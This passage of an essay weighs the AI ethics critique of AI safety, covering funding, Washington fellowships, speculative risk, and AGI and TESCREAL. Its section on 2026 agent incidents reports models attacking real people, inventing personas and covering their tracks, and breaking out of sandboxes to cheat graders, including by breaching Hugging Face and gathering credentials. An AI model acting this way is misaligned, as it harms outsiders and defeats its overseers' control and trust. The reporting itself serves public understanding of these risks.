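A more pointed objection is that rich people pay for ideas that do not threaten their wealth. Ahmed told Overthink that the AI safety community assumes companies will keep selling AI everywhere, so it rarely considers whether people need it for a given purpose. She compared this with the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's 2015 criticism of effective altruism. As Ahmed reads it, Srinivasan argued that the movement makes people feel they are contributing to radical change while they maintain the status quo.

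If donors prefer harmless ideas, people who want to stop AI development altogether should find it hard to raise money. Ahmed said in 2024 that they were "not particularly well funded". Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, has written that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns because these could cost them influence with AI companies. That would be a tactical reason, and a donor who owns no stock in any AI company might have it too.

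Tallinn is harder to fit into this explanation. He had money in Anthropic when he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which would have held Anthropic back too. Wealthy donors also fund AI ethics. The eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar's organisation helps lead Humanity AI, which funds Gebru's institute.

The objection applies to any rich donor, whatever the source of the fortune. It would not apply to a public science agency, though some subjects, such as military uses of AI, are uncomfortable for governments too. Donors probably avoid some ideas that threaten them, but the evidence is too mixed to show whether that is why they chose AI safety.

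### Who gains from warnings of catastrophe?

Some critics go further and say the warnings make money for the people who sponsor them. Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru, responded this way to the pause letter of March 2023, which cited a paper she had co-written. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she objected to the letter's ideas as well as to who gained from them, saying it took questionable ideas for granted and promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. She added that ignoring harms already happening was a privilege some people did not have.

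Mitchell did not tell Reuters how the supporters would benefit. They might benefit because warnings about all-powerful machines work as advertising for the companies that make them, or because a pause would hold back rivals. There was some reason to suspect Musk of wanting to hold back rivals. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that the theory was "quite hilarious".

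Musk was also a less important donor than people thought. Reuters first called his foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "major". His foundation gave about $4.2 million in 2021, which made it the largest donor listed, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. But that same year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum who had no AI company to protect, gave the institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. Musk's gift was well under 1% of that, but few people outside the institute knew about Buterin's gift until 2024.

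SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was a harder test of the idea that the warnings mainly served the leading AI companies. It would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models, and an AI safety group co-sponsored it. If the idea were right, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed the bill, but they opposed it. Musk supported it, but so did many people with nothing to gain.

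This objection applies only to donors with a stake in AI, and would not apply if someone without one funded the same research. Moskovitz and Tallinn both had a stake through Anthropic, so the suspicion is reasonable in their case.

### Advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers inside the US government. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for such posts.

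Critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules for products already on sale. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules on the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and give smaller ones an advantage. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the White House, said that limits on who could work on risky AI would protect the leading companies.

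The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains fellows for about ten weeks and then places them for one or two years, drew most of the attention. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He gave examples of fellows working on fairness audits of AI tools and on the government's free COVID tests. These arrangements are good safeguards against orders from a donor but weaker ones against selection, because a donor who funds people with certain interests may not need to tell them what to do.

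Some of Horizon's later funding may have come from anonymous donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of this. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on gifts from people whose names need not be public. Citizens can't judge a donor's influence if they don't know who the donor is. Ahmed made a related complaint to Hendrix, saying that researchers disclose funding from tobacco companies, but that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down links with effective altruism.

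The sums were small compared with ordinary lobbying. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. But a dollar spent on a fellow may buy more influence, because fellows help write the documents that lobbyists are trying to change.

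It is unclear how much influence the money bought. In May 2024 Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI policy. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, writes that the roadmap made headlines for its focus on innovation, although it also had a section on risks. That was a modest result for donors who had funded fellows in three of the four senators' offices. The donors may have had more influence in the White House. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

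The objection that private wealth should not buy a role in government applies to any large donor, including a foundation that pays for fellows to work on racial bias. It applies more strongly to a company that lobbies for itself. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973 without much complaint, so critics of Horizon presumably object to the particular donors or their ideas as well as the practice. Zwetsloot himself told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that government needs its own permanent expertise and that fellowships are not a long-term solution.

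### Does one field's money starve the other?

AI ethics and AI safety mostly draw on different funds, so money given to AI safety is mostly not taken from AI ethics. If Moskovitz had never heard of AI risk, he would probably have given the money to malaria nets or animal welfare, where much of his other giving goes. Humanity AI's foundations made their pledge after a decade of growth in AI safety funding, so that growth did not prevent AI ethics from gaining a large new source of money.

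Public money is a partial exception. Ahmed told Overthink that safety philanthropies had helped create a $20 million grant programme at the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds much of the country's academic research. The programme would have left less money for AI ethics if the agency contributed funds it would otherwise have spent on studying discrimination, but it is unclear whether it did.

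Attention is scarcer than money. Senators have limited time for AI, and Ahmed told Hendrix that politicians who spend it on speculative risks have less for problems with solutions they could test now. Metcalf asked how much "oxygen" the fellowships were taking up. However, he also said that most AI research is already practical but lacks money, attention and a single voice. More funding would meet only some of those needs.

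Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, described a more direct loss. She told Reuters that Twitter's plan to charge researchers for data had already affected her laboratory's study of misinformation. Musk owned Twitter, so in her case a billionaire who warned about future AI was making it harder to study a present harm, but through his company's prices rather than through AI safety grants.

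The competition for attention would arise with any large funder of AI safety, including a government.

### Did the ideas need the money?

Defenders of AI safety reply that its central idea is much older than its wealth. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. In the 1990s Bostrom was discussing the far future with the Extropians, an online group who hoped to transform humanity through technology and offered no salaries. His Future of Humanity Institute did start with a rich man's money, part of a much larger gift to Oxford from the computing entrepreneur James Martin, but its share was enough to employ a few people for three years, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

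Some donors also seem to have changed their minds because of arguments. Tallinn became interested in AI risk by reading Yudkowsky's essays, after Skype had made him rich. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Moskovitz and Tuna on their giving, published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and recommended against donating to it. By 2016 he had accepted much of the case for AI risk, and Open Philanthropy made it a priority. A donor looking for a flattering or profitable theory would be unlikely to have spent four years resisting it. Rich technologists may still be unusually receptive to the idea that technology will decide the world's fate.

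A donor's motives also don't refute a claim, although outsiders often cannot check claims in AI safety for themselves. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers as a pilot and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and had only one coder, and the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations seriously.

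Critics can accept all of this, because their best argument is that money affects which claims get a hearing. There may be thousands of plausible worries about AI, and donors help decide which of them get institutes, fellowships and polling organisations. Ahmed told Overthink that AI safety would not have reached the public without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy. Wiener's warning fits her view, since for decades very few people worked on the problem he described, until donors began to fund it.

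AI also improved enormously in those years, and Ahmed herself treats the release of ChatGPT as the main reason for the alarm of 2023. FTX, one of the field's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. When Ahmed began her research that year, she wondered whether the community might dissolve within twelve months. Instead, she told Hendrix, it became "bigger than ever". The ideas still had support, because Open Philanthropy was still paying and the institutes and forums already existed. But their fame grew fastest just after much of the money had disappeared, which is hard to explain by money alone.

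Metcalf and his co-editor Jenna Burrell believe that wealth also silences critics. They told Hendrix that they had assembled the First Monday issue containing Ahmed's study from papers that had been hard to publish, some after reviewers objected to their discussing power. These reviewers worked for academic journals and conferences, which effective altruists do not control. The pressure Metcalf described came from the norms of computer science, and it would have existed even if Moskovitz had never funded AI safety.

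The critics often treat the ideas as the more basic cause. Émile Torres, a philosopher who worked on AI safety before turning against it, told Hendrix that profit explains perhaps half of what AI companies do, or less, and that almost nobody would be talking about AGI without a set of utopian ideologies. Torres developed this argument in a paper with Gebru. At Truthdig's public event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru explained that she proposed the paper because she was "primarily" interested in the eugenics angle of the AGI movement.

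## The objection that existential risk is speculative

Ethics researchers also object to AI safety's ideas, and one of their most common complaints is that existential risk is speculative. People use the word to make three different claims, all of which would apply to AI safety whoever funded it. Some mean that there is no evidence AI could cause human extinction. Others mean that the case for worrying about extinction multiplies a tiny probability by a huge number of future lives. Still others mean that governments should not base policy on imagined futures, even possible ones. New evidence could refute the first claim, but it would do much less to answer the other two.

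### Is there any evidence?

The simplest version of the objection goes:

1. People should take a danger seriously only if there is evidence that it could happen.
2. No AI system has come close to killing everyone, and nobody has shown how one would.
3. So people should not take extinction by AI seriously.

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, dismissed existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", a remark that Häggström (2024) quotes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. A critic of the pause letter wrote in The Conversation that ChatGPT was "obviously not a path to superintelligence". Bristow and colleagues list more specific complaints: that safety researchers do not explain how AI would kill everyone, put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence, and draw a bad analogy with nuclear weapons.

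Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sides with AI safety, sets out the opposing case. He argues that people could build a machine far better than themselves at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and that they could do so fairly soon. Unless they take great care over its goals, he says, the machine may put those goals ahead of human welfare. He adds that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, an idea that safety researchers call instrumental convergence.

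Häggström complains that ethics researchers who dismiss the risk rarely explain which step of the argument is wrong. The complaint is fair, but critics can reply that people who predict a catastrophe have to prove their case, and in 2024 the case rested mostly on theory. Häggström mentions two examples of deception by GPT-4, which he himself calls "isolated and relatively harmless".

### What AI agents did in 2026

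Much more evidence exists now, most of it about agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well seven AI models could break into a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

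AISI had made this easier by leaving the internet connected, switching off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions.

Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as "personas", so perhaps it thought they were part of the test. To examine this excuse, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs they let the model carry on with a simulated internet, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. After about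 four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they answered that the attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on how that question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer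 might also have such a file. One newer model, Opus 5.5, did not attack at all, but it may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) explains that this matters outside a laboratory because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. A model that answers an ethics question correctly may still do the wrong thing several hours into a difficult job.

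OpenAI's agents got much further. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been working alone and offline turned an internal software server into a message board, where they shared ways of getting online. In July they exploited previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and then gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The agents posted their first message on May 12, but OpenAI did not understand what was happening until a security alert on July 19.

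The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the right answers, but they kept breaking into systems because they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had found them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its models, many of which it had discovered months late. One model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, and its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's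 training probably rewarded cheating that the scoring programs failed to detect. His explanation doesn't require the models to be malicious, but it suggests that the problem will recur wherever developers train models with scoring programs that can be fooled.

How often agents behave this badly depends heavily on the conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four cases of Claude models breaking into outside systems, and no other incidents as severe. In all four, Claude was taking a test built by the same outside partner, with instructions that wrongly described it as offline. But the search found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts, so a break-in was probably impossible in most of the others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*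 (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) of AISI's test. Neither figure measures how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

### How far this supports a fear of extinction

These incidents refute the claim that there is no evidence at all. Capable agents have deceived people, worked together without permission and broken into companies, sometimes after questioning in their written reasoning whether they were allowed to. They also did some of what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. Agents also found and combined new security flaws, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models merely repeat what they have read.

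Cheating by AI agents is still far from human extinction. To kill everyone, an AI would have to be able to overpower people, keep going after they noticed, and do something lethal on a global scale. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents wanted to hurt or rule anyone. A single careful maintainer stopped Mythos 5's malicious code, and AISI shut down its test within about an hour of the alert. Better agents might be much harder to stop, and OpenAI's agents went on for weeks. But the incidents don't show whether AI will improve faster than the defences against it.

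Some people accept the facts but object to how others describe them. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reports that researchers are increasingly worried, but criticizes the word "rogue" for treating software as a person and obscuring other issues. On this view, companies are to blame for what their agents do. That may be right, but careless companies could still cause a catastrophe.

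How much the incidents should change someone's mind also depends on what they believed before. Suppose, for illustration, that such incidents are ten times as likely if AI will one day threaten human survival as they are if it won't. Someone who previously put the chance of such a threat at 1% should raise it to about 9%. Someone who put it at one in a million should raise it to only one in 100,000, and could reasonably go on ignoring it. So two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether AI safety deserves attention.

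### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The objection to the arithmetic goes:

1. The case for AI safety depends on multiplying a tiny reduction in risk by a vast number of future people.
2. The same method would justify spending almost any amount on almost any danger that someone can imagine.
3. So it is a bad reason to spend money on AI safety.

Torres made this objection in magazine essays in 2021, before the worst of the quarrel. The essays targeted an argument people had actually made, which multiplies a small reduction in risk by a very large number of future lives. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* estimates that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ human lives, if most of them were simulated minds running on computers. If a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, its expected value is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁵⁸ = 10⁴⁹ lives. About eight billion people are alive today, so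 by this calculation the donation does more than 10³⁹ times as much good as saving all of them.

Critics see that result as a reason to distrust the method. Evidence hardly affects the answer, because a donation a trillion times less effective would still save an expected 10³⁷ lives. The answer also depends heavily on whether the donation is more likely to help or harm. If it has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a billion and a 49% chance of raising it by as much, the expected gain is 2 × 10⁴⁷ lives. If the two percentages are swapped, the result is an equally large expected loss. Gebru's argument that AI safety money speeds up dangerous AI is a reason to swap them, and nobody can measure such chances to within two percentage points.

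Many critics would reject the calculation even if they trusted the probabilities. Bristow and colleagues describe AI safety's values as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including future generations. They say ethics researchers give priority to equality or the worst off. Someone with those values might refuse to let simulated people in the distant future outweigh a tenant wrongly evicted because of an algorithm.

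Many safety researchers say they don't need this argument, because they think the risk is large and near. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026).

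| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting 10⁵⁸ future people | Expected lives saved, counting only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 10⁴⁹ | 8 |
| One in a thousand | 10⁵⁵ | 8 million |

Reducing the risk by one in a billion would save only eight people now alive, on average, so the case for doing it depends almost entirely on the distant future. Cutting a 10% risk to 9.9% would save eight million of them, which would be worth a great deal even to someone who gave future people no weight. That answers the objection to tiny probabilities, but it relies on a high estimate of the risk. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, because there are no past human extinctions to check it against. A critic can therefore accept the second row of the table and still ask what evidence there is for the 10%, or that a particular project would lower the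 risk at all.

### Imagined futures and policy

Some critics would object to policy based on existential risk even if they thought the risk was real:

1. Governments should base policy on harms that people can document, after consulting those affected.
2. Nobody can document an imagined future or consult its victims, so the people who imagine it decide what counts as a danger.
3. So imagined futures are the wrong basis for policy, even if they are possible.

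Gebru and her three colleagues took a similar view in their reply to the pause letter, warning against a "fantasized" utopia or apocalypse. Scholars in science studies had raised the same objection in an earlier dispute over nanotechnology. Bristow and colleagues report a related suspicion that the people who imagine these futures are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent backgrounds, whose fears may differ from everyone else's.

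The critic in The Conversation gave the example of Canada, where politicians in 2023 were using fears about AI's long-term dangers to hurry a bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The critic wanted time to consult people already affected by AI, and thought a rushed law could favour the leading companies and create a market for AI auditors. Parliament never passed the bill, which lapsed in January 2025. But extinction scenarios do reach politicians. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the unstated assumptions behind existential risk, notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament.

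The objection is more convincing as a complaint about method than as a reason to ignore speculative risks altogether. Governments plan for nuclear war and for pandemics worse than any on record, and few people think they should wait until people have been harmed. But engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident partly from how often pumps and valves fail, and climate scientists can check their models against past temperatures. Forecasts of extinction by AI have had no comparable checks, so they depend more on the judgment of the people who make them.

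The recent incidents weaken this objection for some policies. AISI is now restricting internet access and monitoring its tests as they run. Those measures respond to documented events, and anyone worried about extinction would want them too. A long halt to AI development is harder to justify from the incidents alone, because its supporters mostly argue from what future systems might do.

### Did the evidence change critics' minds?

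If doubt about the evidence drove the hostility, the incidents of 2026 should have softened it. Some former sceptics did change their minds. The historian Rutger Bregman used to agree with critics who called AI "a con", a word Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna used in the title of their 2025 book. When he met young researchers working on the danger of rogue AI, he thought, "what a waste of talent". In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says he was listening to the wrong experts. The journalist Dylan Matthews makes a similar point in *The AI people have been right a lot*. When he attended an effective altruism conference in 2015, he thought of the movement as mainly about global health and animal welfare. He now works for Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, so critics of the field's funding would not find him very persuasive.

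The change has also reached the political left, where many of AI safety's critics are. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, compared the summer's reports to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one can expect more. The magazine summarised his message as "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

None of these three is an AI ethics researcher, and it is hard to name a prominent one who has made a similar reversal. Gebru had not done so by October 1, 2026, when she gave an interview after most of the incidents had become public. Goodman (2026) published it as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Its summary describes what AI companies are doing as "a ploy for regulatory capture", which means an industry gaining control of its own regulators, and contrasts this with holding the companies liable under existing laws.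 This objection to the companies' power does not depend on whether their agents are dangerous.

Several journalists also kept the old conclusion and explained the alarm by pointing to who profits from it. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, blamed a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, attributed the story of extinction to the AI industry. Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Franzen was less suspicious of motives but worried more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

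This counts somewhat against the idea that a lack of evidence was the whole cause of the hostility, but the incidents are only a few months old and researchers may change their minds without announcing it. Nobody seems to have measured whether ethics researchers in general have become friendlier. Those who began by thinking extinction almost impossible also had little reason to change their minds, as the one-in-a-million calculation shows.

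Critics may also distrust the sources. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and anyone who believes that warnings of catastrophe are advertising can treat a company's admissions as more advertising. That argument is hard to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. It is also hard to apply to AISI's report, because AISI is a government body and the report embarrassed AISI itself. But distrust of companies could still affect how critics interpret these events, so money can influence a dispute that seems to be only about evidence.

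Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* accepts that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophe, though it takes no position on extinction. It asks why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the future. People who argue this way can accept all the new evidence and become more hostile to the AI companies, including those that AI safety donors helped to start.

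## The objection to general intelligence

Many ethics researchers think nobody should try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether or not it could ever kill anyone. They argue that no one can properly test a machine meant to do everything, and that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more or less of. Gebru and Torres add that the ideal of general intelligence descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. All of these arguments would still apply if government grants funded AI safety.

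### A machine with no defined job

Engineers normally test a product against a description of what it should do. For example, they can check whether a translation program turns Amharic into correct English. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres, reports their argument that AGI has no such description, so people "cannot design appropriate tests" for it. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build tools with defined uses instead.

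If a program passes 300 trials picked at random from the situations it will be used in, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, since a program that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a tester can't draw a random sample for a program meant to handle anything a person might ask, because the tester doesn't know which situations to pick from.

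Definitions of AGI don't help testers much. *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, collects several. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", and a standard textbook describes a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment, but neither lists what to test. The guide's example of what can go wrong is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarize academic papers, solve maths problems and more. Users soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

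One reply to the objection is that people already use general-purpose tools safely by testing them for each purpose. A hospital could test a general model on its own discharge letters and ignore its other abilities. This works if the hospital does the testing, but a company that sells a chatbot to everyone leaves most of its customers to find the failures themselves.

A defined task also doesn't guarantee safety. A bank's lending model has a narrow task and can still discriminate. The agents in AISI's July test had a defined task, and some of them attacked real people. The danger there came from giving a narrow task to a system that could do far more than the task required. AI safety researchers have a similar worry, so the engineering argument ought to appeal to them.

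### Is intelligence one thing?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticized the benchmarks that researchers used to show that AI was becoming more general. A benchmark is a set of test data with a way of scoring the answers. The paper compares the most famous benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book, where the Muppet Grover finds rooms for carrots and for things that tickle, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

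They complained that the benchmarks did not measure what people said they measured, which researchers call a lack of construct validity. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, was supposed to test whether a computer could recognize objects in general. Its categories ranged from particular breeds of dog to "New Zealand beach", and 45% of its pictures came from the United States, compared with about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators, who wanted to test language understanding, asked colleagues for ideas, got 30 proposals and chose among them partly for practical reasons such as licensing. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in January 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

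Raji and colleagues did not think a bigger benchmark would solve this, because no benchmark could cover everything. They recommended tests of specific tasks, along with audits and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. Researchers who measure the newest models still cite the paper, for example in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). But it has limited bearing on AGI, which Raji and colleagues expressly set aside. They showed that a high score was poor evidence of general ability, but they did not show that systems with high scores lacked it.

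In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) went further and questioned the concept of intelligence itself. They call it a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having, and people with different values will decide differently.

They also recount the long dispute over g, the general factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, the method behind g, can show that a single underlying ability would explain the scores, but it cannot rule out other explanations. Suppose that memory, vocabulary and arithmetic are unrelated skills of equal importance. One test draws on memory and vocabulary, another on vocabulary and arithmetic, and a third on arithmetic and memory. Any two tests share one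 of their two skills, so their scores correlate at 0.5. A single general ability that correlated at about 0.71 with each test would fit these results perfectly (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5), even though no skill is used in all three tests.

Definitions of AGI involve similar choices. OpenAI's definition excludes unpaid work. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine could make coffee in an unfamiliar American home, a task that investing skill would not help with. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to avoid such disputes by offering "levels of AGI" as a neutral way to compare systems, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the DeepMind researchers left out physical tasks without saying why.

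Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that definitions of AGI involve values, but they object when engineers present those values as technical decisions that only engineers need to make. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) offers the related argument that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder to ask which research goals are worthwhile and who should choose them.

The conceptual argument is a good reason to distrust a forecast that "AGI" will arrive in a particular year, because two forecasters may be predicting different things. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because a machine could outdo people at hacking, persuasion and planning even if no common factor lay behind its skills. Similarly, no single number measures athletic ability, but one person can still be faster, stronger and more agile than another.

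These papers are critical but fairly calm in tone. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful. The argument about eugenics is much more hostile, because it is about the people who want AGI as well as the idea.

### The TESCREAL paper

First Monday published Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL bundle* in April 2024. Torres told the Truthdig audience that the two of them combined the movements' initials to save words, because they kept having to explain that one person, such as Bostrom, had belonged to several overlapping movements. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and related movements.

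Globaia matches each of the seven ideologies with some of the paper's evidence against it:

| Ideology | Main belief | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become something better than human | Julian Huxley, who popularized the word in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Leading figures ranked races by intelligence on the movement's mailing list in 1996 |
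| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world | Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people have more children |
| Cosmism | Our successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel, who wrote a manifesto for it, co-edited the first book on AGI |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is a very important problem | Leading figures approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence |
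| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism tried out a system that scored people partly by IQ |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom wrote that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" |

In their historical argument, Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, coined the word in 1883 and wanted people with desirable traits to have more children. Governments later put the idea into practice by force. California sterilized people it considered unfit from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a model. The second wave followed the development of genetic engineering, which made it possible to imagine improving people within a single generation and by their own choice. Gebru and Torres place modern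 transhumanism in this wave. They argue that the other ideologies are closely connected to transhumanism and so share its ancestry.

Gebru and Torres say the seven ideologies also have overlapping memberships, discriminatory attitudes and great influence in the technology industry. They say followers of all seven expect technology to bring either paradise or the end of the world. They call these predictions "two sides of the same coin" because both make AGI the most important thing anyone could work on.

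Goertzel is the main link to AGI. He and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on the subject in 2007, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested its title. Goertzel wanted to build "transhuman AGI". Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she had expected a subtle connection to eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one.

The rest of the paper concerns present harms. Gebru and Torres describe the lack of proper tests, the energy that very large models use, and the Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, some for as little as $1.32 an hour. They also argue that the big companies draw money away from more useful projects. An executive at Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said that investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, even though the companies' large models handled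 those languages badly.

### How much of the paper is about money?

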